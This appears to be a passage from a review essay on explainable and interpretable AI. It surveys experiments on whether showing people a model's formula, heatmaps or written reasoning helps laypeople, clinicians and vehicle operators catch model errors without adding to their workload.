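She argues that an imitation can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, the user can't tell which cases are in the other 10%, and so can't fully trust it in any case. An imitation may also agree for the wrong reasons. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, and both are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could match its predictions closely. A judge who read that explanation would wrongly conclude that the model used race. This objection applies more to LIME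 than to exact SHAP values.

Many engineers accept these risks because they expect black boxes to be more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data organised into meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data, and the team gained more from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also points to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It has more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and past offences.

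The trade-off between accuracy and readability is sometimes real. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable model, and imitations built from explanations lost little of the black box's accuracy. But the paper also has an example that supports Rudin. During development, the researchers caught a mistake in which reading the obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation, whereas a team with a readable model has only that model to debug.

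Rudin also argues that seeing the model would show judges what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects many don't know this. She adds that a short model has fewer entries to get wrong. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes that, for certain important decisions, the law should forbid black-box models when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be.

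### One formula, shown or hidden

If she is right about judges, people who can see a model should be better at noticing what it has missed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published a revised version of the paper in 2021.

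Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model that used two of these facts or all eight, and either showed or hid its weights. A fifth group had no model. The two-input version was:

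price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) − $260,000

This puts a one-bathroom, 925-square-foot apartment at $1,015,000, though it sold for $925,000. The researchers built the eight-input version around the same weights and chose ordinary apartments that both versions priced the same when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The groups therefore got identical advice and differed only in what they could see of the model.

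Each participant practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's price, giving an estimate and then learning the actual price. They then saw twelve new apartments but weren't shown the actual prices. For each one, they first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it, and estimated the sale price themselves.

The last two apartments had odd layouts, chosen to exploit a flaw in the formula. It adds $350,000 for a bathroom even if it takes space from the only bedroom. The eleventh apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two versions of the model priced it at about $1.19 million and $1.10 million. The twelfth, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both versions priced it at about $1.5 million. The researchers put these two last because people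 trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

### Predicting, following and correcting the model

The first three columns of figures are averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants.

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between their estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the sale price | Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
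|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible model, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Visible model, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Hidden model, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Hidden model, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

People who could see the two-input formula were much better at predicting the model's output (p < 0.001). Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw none. Rudin recommends models with few terms because people can handle only about five to nine items at once. Eight inputs are within that range but were too many here.

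On ordinary apartments, following the model improved people's estimates. The model, a two-input formula, was wrong by about $178,000 on average, while people without a model were wrong by $331,000. People with a hidden model were wrong by about $233,000, and people with a visible one by about $240,000. Both groups got roughly three-fifths of the improvement they would have got by copying the model's answer, so seeing inside the model didn't help and may have made estimates slightly worse.

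Seeing the formula also didn't lead people to follow the model's advice more closely. The researchers had predicted that people with the visible two-input model would stay closer to its prices than people with the hidden eight-input model, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Across all four groups, people with a visible model strayed about $12,000 further from its prices than people with a hidden one (p = 0.016).

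The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment was plainly too high, so people needed to depart from it. Those with a visible model departed less than those with a hidden one (p = 0.003), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The exact errors can't be calculated because the apartment never existed. The two-bathroom apartment did have a sale price, and people with a visible model made larger errors on it (p < 0.001). However, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price for that apartment, so the evidence from it is less consistent. People with no model estimated its price better than people with either a visible or a hidden model.

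Participants who could see the formula followed it a little less when it was useful and more when it was badly wrong. For the second experiment, the researchers preregistered the prediction that a visible model would make people worse at correcting large errors. They divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and recruited 750 new participants. The prediction held for the three-bathroom apartment (p < 0.001).

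In another experiment, showing people how a model worked also did little to make them use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. Some saw curves showing how each input affected the model's prediction. They were slightly more willing to use the model and slightly more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. Letting people adjust the prediction made them significantly more willing to use the model. Each group had only 40 to 56 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the curves.

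*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) provides some contrary evidence from sales forecasting. The group that saw how the statistical model worked but had no extra controls for adjusting it had the lowest relative error. Oddly, the people who received no explanation reported understanding the model best.

A display can also change how often people agree with advice without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people with the simplest display followed correct AI advice in 67.8% of cases and overrode wrong advice in 43.8%. People with the richest display followed correct advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%), so underreliance fell by nearly as much as overreliance rose. Because the advice was right about three-quarters of the time, agreeing more often would have raised overall accuracy from about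 62% to 67%. A firm that measured only accuracy could mistake that increase for better judgment.

### Why seeing the formula might hide an error

The third apartment experiment seemed to contradict the first two, because people with a visible model were no worse than those with a hidden one at correcting the model's large errors. The 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, then went back and revised their estimates with a model's help.

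Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is information overload, in which people busy with the weights may fail to notice that an apartment is strange. Participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without seeing the weights. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who could see the two-input formula guessed that price well, so they started from a figure that was far too high.

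The fourth experiment separated the two reasons. Its 800 participants all had the two-input model and did not have to guess its price, which removed that anchor. Half saw a warning beside the odd apartments saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account. The researchers also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model priced the two at about $1.5 million and $1.1 million.

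| Average estimate | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula still stayed closer to the model's inflated prices (p < 0.001 for both apartments). They had made no guesses of their own, so anchoring on such guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one it shrank to about $50,000, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

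This is good evidence that the formula distracted people from the apartment, but "overload" may be the wrong name for it, because two weights and a constant are not much to read. If the amount of information were the problem, eight weights should have done more harm than two, yet in both of the first two experiments people who saw two weights gave the higher estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. People who saw eight weights did worst on the ordinary apartments, which supports the overload explanation, but the difference in price estimates was only about 1% of the average price.

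A formula may instead direct people's attention to the inputs it uses. Someone who has just multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000 has a reason to think about bathrooms, but no reason to compare that number with the number of bedrooms. Weerts and colleagues saw something similar when SHAP drew people's attention to a pupil's absences without improving their answers. Or the arithmetic may make a bad price look well founded. The warning would help in any of these cases, since it told people what was wrong with the apartment. Researchers would have to track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud to distinguish these explanations, and these experiments did neither.

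People who see the formula may also learn its faults. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's. Those with the visible two-input model soon gave estimates close to the model's prices before seeing them, presumably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. That would usually improve their estimates, since the model was more accurate than they were, but it would lead them to repeat the model's error on an apartment with three bathrooms.

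The revised version suggests warning people about unusual inputs, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. The warning is the hardest to reproduce outside the laboratory, because the researchers had deliberately picked apartments they knew the model would get wrong. A real system would need a second model to detect unusual cases, and it would miss some of them and flag some ordinary ones.

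### What is left of Rudin's argument

The results suggest that ordinary users may not notice what a model leaves out, even when they can see the model. People with the visible two-input formula were in much the same position as Rudin's judge. They could see the number of bedrooms on the screen and could see that the formula ignored it, yet they corrected the model less than people who couldn't see its weights.

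The results don't show that she is wrong to prefer a readable model to an explained black box, because the hidden model came without any explanation. To test her claim, an experimenter would have to give one group the formula and another group an opaque model with, say, SHAP values. The participants were also laypeople, and they earned a flat fee however careless their estimates were. An experienced estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a warning.

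Visible weights are still useful for auditing a model. The researchers designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same formula can help a reviewer who has days to look for a model's weak points but distract an operator who is estimating the price of one apartment.

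Rudin's example from medicine suggests that an explanation is sometimes enough for this work. A neural network that read X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs. She thinks an interpretable model would have revealed this, but concedes that an explained one would have too.

An organisation can use a readable model without showing operators its weights. A bank or hospital could give the full formula to its validators and show operators only the score, with a warning when a case is unusual. This would fit Rudin's proposed rules, which concern the kind of model an organisation uses or how that model compares with a readable one. If a readable model and an opaque one are equally accurate, and operators do about equally well with either, the reviewer's needs are a good reason to choose the readable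 one.

### When people can predict an algorithm

People can also learn what an algorithm will do without seeing its formula. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that people can predict even a very complicated algorithm if it is available (the idea behind it comes readily to mind), compact (it amounts to a single idea) and aligned (it applies the idea as the person would).

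They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Participants never saw the algorithms' rules. Each looked at a feed that one of the algorithms had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other twenty, barely better than guessing. They predicted even the hardest of the five more accurately (79.6%) than the easiest of the others (61.6%).

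A model's technical simplicity had little effect on whether people could predict its output. They could predict how a deep-learning model ranked posts by toxicity because their existing idea of toxicity roughly matched the model's. They could not predict a ranking by the share of punctuation marks that were commas, even though it is easy to calculate, because hardly anyone thought of commas. By this account, Rudin's short formulas are only one way to make a model predictable.

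The theory is less tidy than the results make it look. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition, and "aligned" is close to "predictable" by definition, since it requires the person and the algorithm to reach the same answer. Some people also predicted well for the wrong reasons. Ranking these posts by likes gave the same order as ranking them by retweets, so a participant who thought the algorithm used retweets could score perfectly even if it used only likes. Among people with the five predictable algorithms, 61% described the rule correctly or nearly so.

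Popowski and colleagues did not examine whether the rankings were good, and they note that spotting an algorithm's errors often requires knowing how it works inside. Predicting the output is useful to someone who wants to know how a platform will treat a post, or to a field worker who must apply a rule without a computer. An operator also has to judge the case, which is a different skill. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the price model's output gave the worst estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. Many of those with a hidden model apparently assumed, wrongly, that it would mark down such a strange layout, and this mistake may have made their own estimates of the apartment's price less inaccurate.

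## Clinicians diagnosing patients with an AI model

Hospital clinicians have years of training and can injure patients if they make mistakes, unlike the laypeople who estimated apartment prices with nothing at stake. Clinicians might therefore make better use of seeing how the model works. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Across the kinds of explanation they tested, half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses.

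### What clinicians ask for

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The six from intensive care imagined an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they weren't worried about. The four from the emergency department imagined a model ranking a patient as high risk when the patient seemed well.

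The clinicians wanted to know which facts had produced the score, so they could compare it with their own judgment and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. One junior doctor said a bare number would carry less weight than one they understood. The clinicians also wanted to know how certain the score was and what it had not taken into account, such as part of a patient's history. They would accept an imperfect model if they knew where it fell short.

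Intensive care staff wanted to see what had changed in the patient, but had no time to study similar past patients during an emergency. A patient's age might strongly affect the model's score, but showing it would be useless if staff would do the same thing for a patient of any age. Most of the ten clinicians already knew something about machine learning, so others might ask for less explanation or a simpler one.

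*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia, who saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will set off the hospital's early warning system. Two explanation methods listed different factors for the same alert. In one example, only one list included the vital sign that triggered the alarm.

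The tools disagreed with each other, as they did in the fraud experiments, but this didn't much bother the clinicians. They would examine the patient anyway, and they cared more about whether the alert was accurate. Every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the interviews can't show whether a plausible list of factors would make someone believe a false alarm.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new or its user is inexperienced. Later, people judge the tool by how often its alerts turn out to be right.

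### The ward, the hospital and the committee

A team that divides its limited time among wards is allocating resources, as a planner does, and probably needs less explanation than the clinician at the bedside. One doctor in the Australian study trusted the tool to provide "a list of people that I should see, as a high priority", but not to choose drugs or doses. A nurse thought assigning a bed needed less explanation than diagnosing pneumonia. The emergency clinicians in Toronto also expected a risk score to help them allocate resources.

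For a team that visits patients on different wards, it matters more that a score of 70 means the same on every ward and that false alarms don't take up its limited visits. But these remarks come from bedside staff, and people who spend all day deciding which patients need attention might want something else.

A hospital committee that decides whether to approve a model acts as a reviewer. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, including what decision the tool changes, whether its developers studied similar patients, how they defined the outcome, and who is accountable when it fails. These questions also suit a committee well, and none of them is about why the model gave one patient a particular score.

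A committee may still want a global explanation before approving a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The predictions might be accurate, but they could go wrong if the hospital's priests changed their routine.

### A model built to mislead

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and a team at the University of Michigan tested whether such a review protects patients when the model is biased, and published the results in *JAMA* in December 2023. The university describes the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

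The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. A patient can have several of these at once, or none.

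Each clinician saw nine patients. They assessed the first two without a model, so the researchers could measure the clinicians' own accuracy. For six others, they saw a model's scores for the three diseases, three times from a reasonably accurate model and three times from one the researchers had deliberately biased. For the ninth, they saw advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the model's scores and 226 to see the scores with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

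One biased model gave a high score for pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and unrelated to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
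|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model, scores and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, scores and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the accurate model, but the margins of error overlap widely. With the biased model, they recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps might have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss or made it slightly worse. The experiment shows that they gave much less protection than regulators hoped for, though it can't show that they were useless.

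The biased model also lowered diagnostic accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it. On these figures, showing scores without explanations would lower a hospital's overall accuracy if the model behaved like the biased one for more than about a fifth of patients (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

### Why the heatmaps did not help

A heatmap can protect a patient from a wrong score only if the clinician notices the highlighted area, recognises that it is irrelevant to the disease, concludes that the score is unreliable, and makes the diagnosis without it. If the clinician misses any of these steps, the heatmap will seem to support the wrong score.

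Heatmaps make the second and third steps difficult. As Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model is using but not what it has found there. For example, colour over a patient's bones doesn't show that the model is using bone density to estimate the patient's age.

Two-thirds of the clinicians also did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and fewer than a third had used decision-support tools before. Telling them about such bias might have helped, as the warning about odd apartments did. But that warning described the exact problem, and a hospital that knew exactly what was wrong with its model would presumably fix it.

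Bias of this sort is also nearly invisible in a single case. Suppose a hospital's records include 60 patients aged 80 or over with respiratory failure, and the model gave them all a high score for pneumonia, but only 20 had it. A committee that broke down the results by age would find 40 false positives in this group, but a clinician treating one of these patients would see an elderly person struggling to breathe and a believable high score. Most of the drop in clinicians' accuracy when they saw the biased model's scores was in ruling diseases out, so they were apparently accepting diagnoses that the patients didn't have.

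The committee is therefore better placed to catch the bias and has better tools for doing so. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends using global explanations to check whether features such as age, race or gender carry too much weight, and measuring how the model treats different groups.

The experiment was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. Clinicians in a hospital can ask the patient more questions, but they have less time. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues expected time pressure to make matters worse.

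### Hiding the wrong scores

The bank with the money-laundering alerts considered hiding its score from investigators. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested hiding only some of a model's scores from 259 clinicians in nine states. This time, the clinicians had to choose treatments for the same condition. They first worked through three cases without a model. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's scores, while the other 134 saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and a few correct ones.

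On the diseases where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without a model and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Hiding the scores restored some of this accuracy. But clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without a model, especially if they had never used AI in their work.

They may have taken a missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong. Every participant in this group had ticked a box confirming that a missing score did not necessarily mean this, so a line in the instructions is evidently not enough to prevent the mistake. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for these patients, withholding a needed treatment may be more harmful than giving an unnecessary one.

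The test conditions also favored the idea, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong score, which no hospital could do.

### Large gains from an explained model

A much more encouraging result comes from anaesthesia, where *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) describes a system called Prescience. It predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, either before an operation or five minutes ahead during one. The team developed and tested it on records of about 53,000 procedures at two hospitals.

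The screen shows how much each factor multiplies the usual odds of hypoxaemia. In the paper's example, a high body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. Together they make the odds 2.4 times the usual (1.9 × 1.4 × 0.75 × 1.2). Multiplying these factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so this is an additive feature attribution, like SHAP.

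Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of past operations and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia, using Prescience for about half of the cases. The table shows how often they gave a higher risk to a case that led to hypoxaemia than to one that did not, which would be 50% of the time if they were guessing.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with score and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
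| Before surgery | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Next five minutes | 66% | 78% | 81% |

These gains are large, but no group saw the score alone, so the explanation may have contributed nothing to them. That is quite plausible, because the rest of the table shows that Prescience was more accurate than the doctors. They would have improved just by moving their estimates towards its score, and improved more by copying it. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors departed from the system's prediction, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

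As with the three fraud analysts, five doctors are too few to show how others would have done.

The explanation might be more useful for deciding what to do. An anaesthesiologist can give a patient deeper breaths but can't change the patient's weight during surgery, and about 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the doctor's control. The experiment measured only predictions, so it could not detect this benefit. Hospitals have done little to find out whether it exists. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that machine-learning models for surgical patients remain largely unused at the bedside.

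### The best recent case for explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each, using a short description and one or two scans per case. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

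Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.04). Those who saw the ranked list were no more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. This is the strongest positive result among recent clinical experiments that isolate the added effect of an explanation.

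Part of the 7.2 points may not be due to the explanation, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every form, clinicians' accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the plain diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This is a strict test, because it drops the cases where the advice made most difference. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the reasoning (p = 0.016).

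The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot and correct the model's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning, 63% to 80% with the ranked list, and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. They accepted correct diagnoses a little more often with the reasoning (91% to 94%) than with the plain diagnosis (81% to 90%), so the reasoning seems to have reduced underreliance on the model but not overreliance.

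### No gain on average, and some losses

Nicolson and colleagues found much less. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician in the UK estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like others at 30 weeks.

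| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate cut the error by a third. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6), while confidence rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The fraud analysts showed the same pattern. With only ten people, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement.

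Participants also varied widely around the average. Some became more accurate with the explanations and others less accurate. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, unlike the fraud analysts, whose ratings did not predict their results. A hospital might therefore let clinicians switch explanations off, as several of the Australian interviewees wanted.

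Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and found that feature attributions such as heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI than clearly improved their decisions. Explanations based on examples looked more promising in several studies. But Nicolson and colleagues used examples and still found no reliable gain, which makes it harder to attribute the *JAMA* result to heatmaps alone.

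### Specialists and everyone else

The effect of an explanation seems to depend on the clinician's expertise, although the studies define expertise differently. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

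*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, who see skin complaints but are not dermatologists. The displays included only the AI's prediction and its confidence, similar images, heatmaps, and explanations written by a language model, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

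In Xu's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia University), written explanations gave laypeople their largest improvement in accuracy, about 13%, when the AI was right, but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong.

A likely reason is that physicians can check an explanation against what they know about the disease, while laypeople know little about it and can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing. If so, the junior staff whom the Australian interviewees thought most needed explanations may also be the easiest to mislead.

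Years of practice only roughly predict which clinicians can make that check. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar results for radiologists with more than 12 years' experience and those with less, and for generalists and specialists. In the ultrasound experiment, most participants scanned fetuses every day, but they normally took measurements and had no training in judging age by eye.

When the AI was wrong, physicians as well as laypeople did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Asking for the clinician's opinion first would reduce that danger, but it can also make the AI's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on other diagnostic tools in which early suggestions made doctors more accurate and late ones hardly helped, because by then the doctors had settled on an answer. Similarly, the teams in Douglas County, who opened the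 child-protection score only after their initial discussion, rarely changed their minds.

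## Controllers of vehicles, ships and power plants

Automated systems for drones, ships and power plants mostly recommend actions or carry them out, and seldom give a risk score. One might recommend which drone to send on a mission, or steer a ship past other traffic while a navigator watches. Research on these systems is relevant here because human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have for years measured transparency and workload in the same experiments. Studies of risk scores with fraud analysts and clinicians mostly recorded accuracy, confidence and time. Human-factors experiments also tend to compare the same advice with less and more information attached, which isolates the effect of the extra information.

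### Levels of transparency

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*). A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the first sense if the person using it forgets it is there. In the second sense, which applies here, a system is transparent if its user can see what it is doing and why. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) show in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that the two can conflict. Boeing's developers deliberately made MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX, invisible to pilots, and Skraaning and his colleagues treat the aircraft's fatal accidents as a failure of that design.

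The best-known scheme for the second kind of transparency has three levels. Take a program that recommends a boat over a drone for a search:

- Level 1 is what the system is doing and what it is trying to achieve. It recommends the boat because the mission needs the fastest arrival.
- Level 2 is its reasoning. Rain on the drone's route will slow it by five minutes.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen and how sure it is. The boat should arrive in 15 minutes, give or take three.

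A feature attribution for a risk score would belong at level 2. The score itself, if calibrated, is at level 3 because it expresses how likely an outcome is.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe found that even designers at the laboratory that proposed the scheme had put the same kind of information at different transparency levels. "High transparency" may therefore mean something quite different from one experiment to another.

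### Measuring workload and awareness

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration, and researchers average the six ratings. Filling it in during the task would interrupt the work, so some researchers ask for a single rating every 30 seconds or after each decision. Others measure pupil size, which increases with mental effort, or how long the eyes rest on a display.

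Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. To measure it with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation without warning, hide the screen and ask questions such as which lights were on. They check the answers against what was happening in the simulation. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire in which people judge their own awareness.

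One experiment in the review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir used both SAGAT and SART, and only SAGAT detected a benefit from transparency. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself. If so, a good SART result deserves the same caution as the fraud analysts' stated confidence.

### Two predictions

Transparency could raise workload by giving operators more to read, just as it slowed the fraud analysts. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes a theory that situation awareness and workload compete for the same limited attention. Under this theory, an operator studying the system's reasons has less attention left for the road or the reactor.

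Transparency could also lower workload, because an operator who can't see the system's reasoning may have to reconstruct it. A navigator who sees the ship turn for no obvious reason has to search the chart for whatever it is avoiding. A line on the chart pointing to a ferry would save that search.

Both predictions are plausible, and which one is right should depend on what the operator would have done without the information. For example, the line to the ferry saves the navigator effort only if they would otherwise have looked for the ferry.

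### Seventeen studies

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched for experiments on transparency in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as flying drones or running a nuclear plant. Their search returned 1,714 results, and 17 studies met their criteria. They grouped the studies by what the participants had to do.

| Participant's task | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
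|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | No change where measured | Usually better choices, with mixed results on speed |
| Supervise the system and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Mostly better |
| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Seldom measured |

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency raised workload. The nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. The review concludes that transparency looks promising for the first two kinds of task and doesn't add to workload.

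That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Some of the studies had as few as ten participants, and a study that small can easily miss a real increase in workload. Twelve of the 17 tested people who did not do the job, mostly students or local residents. The studies also reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to pool them, so the reviewers had to compare whether results went up, down or stayed the same.

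### Choosing an uncrewed vehicle

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has run a series of larger experiments in which participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it. These factors have different weights in each mission, and conditions along the route, such as rain, can change them. A program recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts or rejects the advice.

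Participants see how much weight the program gave to each quality and, with high transparency, also see bar charts of its calculations. For example, travel time might matter most, with vehicle A taking 12 minutes and vehicle B 15 before rain on A's route adds five minutes. The charts should then show 17 minutes for A, with a rain symbol above the bar, and 15 for B. If the program has overlooked the rain, the chart shows 12 minutes for A and no symbol. Participants can catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map, which still shows the rain.

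In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students. Each student completed 100 missions with each display, and the program's advice was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported a lower workload. The drop in workload was statistically significant but small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

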